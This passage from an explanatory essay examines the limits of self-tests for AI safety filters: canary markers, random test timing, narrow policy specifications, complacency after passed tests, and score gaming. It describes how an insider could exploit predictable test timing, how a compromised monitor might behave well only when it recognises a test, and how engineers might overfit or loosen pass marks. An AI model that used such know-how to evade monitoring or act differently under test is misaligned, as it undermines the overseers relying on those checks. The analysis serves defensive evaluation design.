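Leong points out that an alarm threshold above 0.7 would catch the evasive replies, but didn't test one. A higher threshold would probably also raise more false alarms, for example when a model words a correct answer unexpectedly. Feeding one wrong answer to the scoring program before the experiment would have revealed the problem.

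The results don't show whether recognising probes helps an attacker. With GPT-5.1, the attacker who ignored the probes never succeeded either, and each attacker used a different attack. Leong draws no conclusion from these results about rotating second classifiers.

### What rotation can and can't hide

Rotation prevents an attacker from learning one canary and relying on it for months, but it doesn't hide what canaries have in common. Leong's attackers couldn't predict the questions, but they recognised many of them because they were short and factual. The company's markers are long random strings, so they would be even easier to spot. An outsider doesn't gain much by recognising a marker, since they can already send whatever they like. Recognition matters more for an attacker who has taken over a component and wants it to behave correctly during tests.

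The timing of the tests also needs to vary. If an employee can switch off the input filter and knows that a marker arrives every five minutes, they can switch it off just after one test and back on before the next, giving an accomplice four unprotected minutes. If the tests instead arrive at random times, still averaging one every five minutes, one such gap has a 45% chance (e^(−4/5)) of going undetected. The chance that ten gaps all go undetected is about 0.03%.

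Random timing would make a missing-alert alarm unreliable if the alarm is set for a test every five minutes. The company can draw up each day's random timetable in advance and give it only to the test program and the watcher. Anyone who controls either program will still be able to see the timetable.

### Harms the specification leaves out

A filter can meet its specification exactly and still allow serious harm. The start-up test won't reveal this, because the people who write its items take the right answers from the same specification.

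The company's input filter blocks requests about biological weapons. A request for help making a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon, would get through. No test item would fail as a result, because the policy doesn't require the filter to block that request.

Real services have gaps like this. UK AISI explains that some monitoring models cover only one category of misuse, which leaves other categories much easier to attack. Even in a category with safeguards, its testers found harmful requests that some systems answered without a jailbreak.

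The text of a request doesn't always contain the information needed to judge it. Companies often hire security professionals to break into their systems to find weaknesses, and these professionals' requests can look just like a criminal's. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. If 90 professionals and 10 criminals send the same text, a filter that reads only the text must block all 100 or allow all 100. Anthropic expects Claude Fable 5 to block such requests until the company has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. A filter will pass the self-test if it follows its company's policy, whether that policy is to block these requests or allow them.

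Harm can also build up over a conversation. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention. A filter that checks each message separately could judge every one correctly under its specification and still miss what the whole conversation is about.

A narrow specification is sometimes the right choice, because a broader filter would block more legitimate work. But the company should know what it has left out. Thezvi argues that having an answer to each danger on your own list is little evidence about other dangers, unless you made the list without thinking about how you would handle the dangers on it. The company could therefore ask two outsiders to list harms independently, without showing them the policy.

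The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many harms are missing from both. Suppose one outsider lists 20 harms, the other lists 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second outsider found 12 of the first one's 20 harms, or 60%. If the second outsider also found 60% of all harms, the total is 15/0.6 = 25. The two outsiders named 23 different harms, so about two are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because people tend to think of the same obvious harms. The company can check how many of the 23 its policy covers.

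### When people trust the green result

A working filter still misses 5% of harmful requests, even when it blocks all 14 markers. Suppose a customer reports that the assistant answered a question about growing a dangerous bacterium, and the engineer on duty dismisses the report because the filter blocked every marker. The report could easily be true.

There seems to be no study of whether passed self-tests make people who run AI services less careful. The effect is plausible, and other good news about a safeguard has falsely reassured people before. Anthropic rated the risk of known biological and chemical weapons as very low while its classifiers were missing from the contractors' platforms. The Next Web considers this gap the most serious disclosure in the August report.

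On the other hand, a blocking test keeps the route closed whether or not anyone looks at the screen, so removing it to keep people alert would be a bad trade. It would be better to replace the green light with a sentence such as "14 of 14 markers blocked at 09:05; 5% of new harmful requests missed in October". The company could also run its own experiment by hiding the test result from half of the engineers who handle complaints and comparing how many complaints each half investigates.

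A test result can also become a target. Wahi describes three ways people can improve a score without improving what it is meant to measure, and all three could happen with a self-test. Engineers could train a filter on the test items, edit the monitor's instructions until it passes, or make several versions of a filter and release whichever scores best.

The last of these can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. Suppose engineers retrain the filter ten times, and every version has only a 90% chance of blocking each test item. If the test allows two misses, each version has an 11% chance of passing. If their errors are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one will pass. The engineers would then release it as the best version, although it is no better than the other nine.

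Wahi points out that scores that are too high by the same amount for every version still rank the versions correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the errors favour some versions over others, so the company should measure the winner again on new requests.

Engineers may also loosen the pass mark to get a release through. Thezvi expects AI developers to rewrite a risk threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Similarly, if a safeguard fails to block three test cases before an urgent release, an engineer will be tempted to allow three misses. A new pass mark shouldn't apply to the release that prompted it.

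### Which failures each kind of test reveals

The table sorts possible failures at the hypothetical company. A full evaluation here includes the quarterly examination, hundreds of new harmful requests, work by skilled red-teamers, and staged attacks on the reviewers.

| Possible failure | Start-up test | Full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| An old setting switches off the input filter for contractors | Reveals it | Reveals it |
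| Someone raises the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| The output filter finds a match, but the server ignores it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| The input filter stops detecting a whole category of harm | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| The miss rate on new requests rises from 5% to 15% | Usually misses it | Reveals it |
| The filter is overfitted to the test items | Misses it | Reveals it, if the requests are new |
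| An expert can find a universal jailbreak in ten minutes | Misses it | Probably reveals it |
| Reviewers dismiss half of the real attacks they see | Misses it | Reveals it |
| Someone later invents a new kind of attack | Misses it | Misses it |
| The policy omits a harm that nobody has thought of | Misses it | Misses it |
| A route is missing even from the traced list | Misses it | Misses it |
| The monitor behaves well whenever it recognises a test | Misses it | Misses it, unless some tests are well disguised |

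An update designed to weaken one category could fall into either of the first two groups, depending on how much it weakens the category and how many items the start-up test has for that category.

The company depends largely on people outside it to find the failures that both kinds of test miss. An outside tip, for example, exposed the contractors' key to Mythos Preview. The company should publish an address for such reports and have someone try to reproduce each one, even when every test has passed. If the filter worked as the policy specified, the company needs to change the policy before it writes a new test item.
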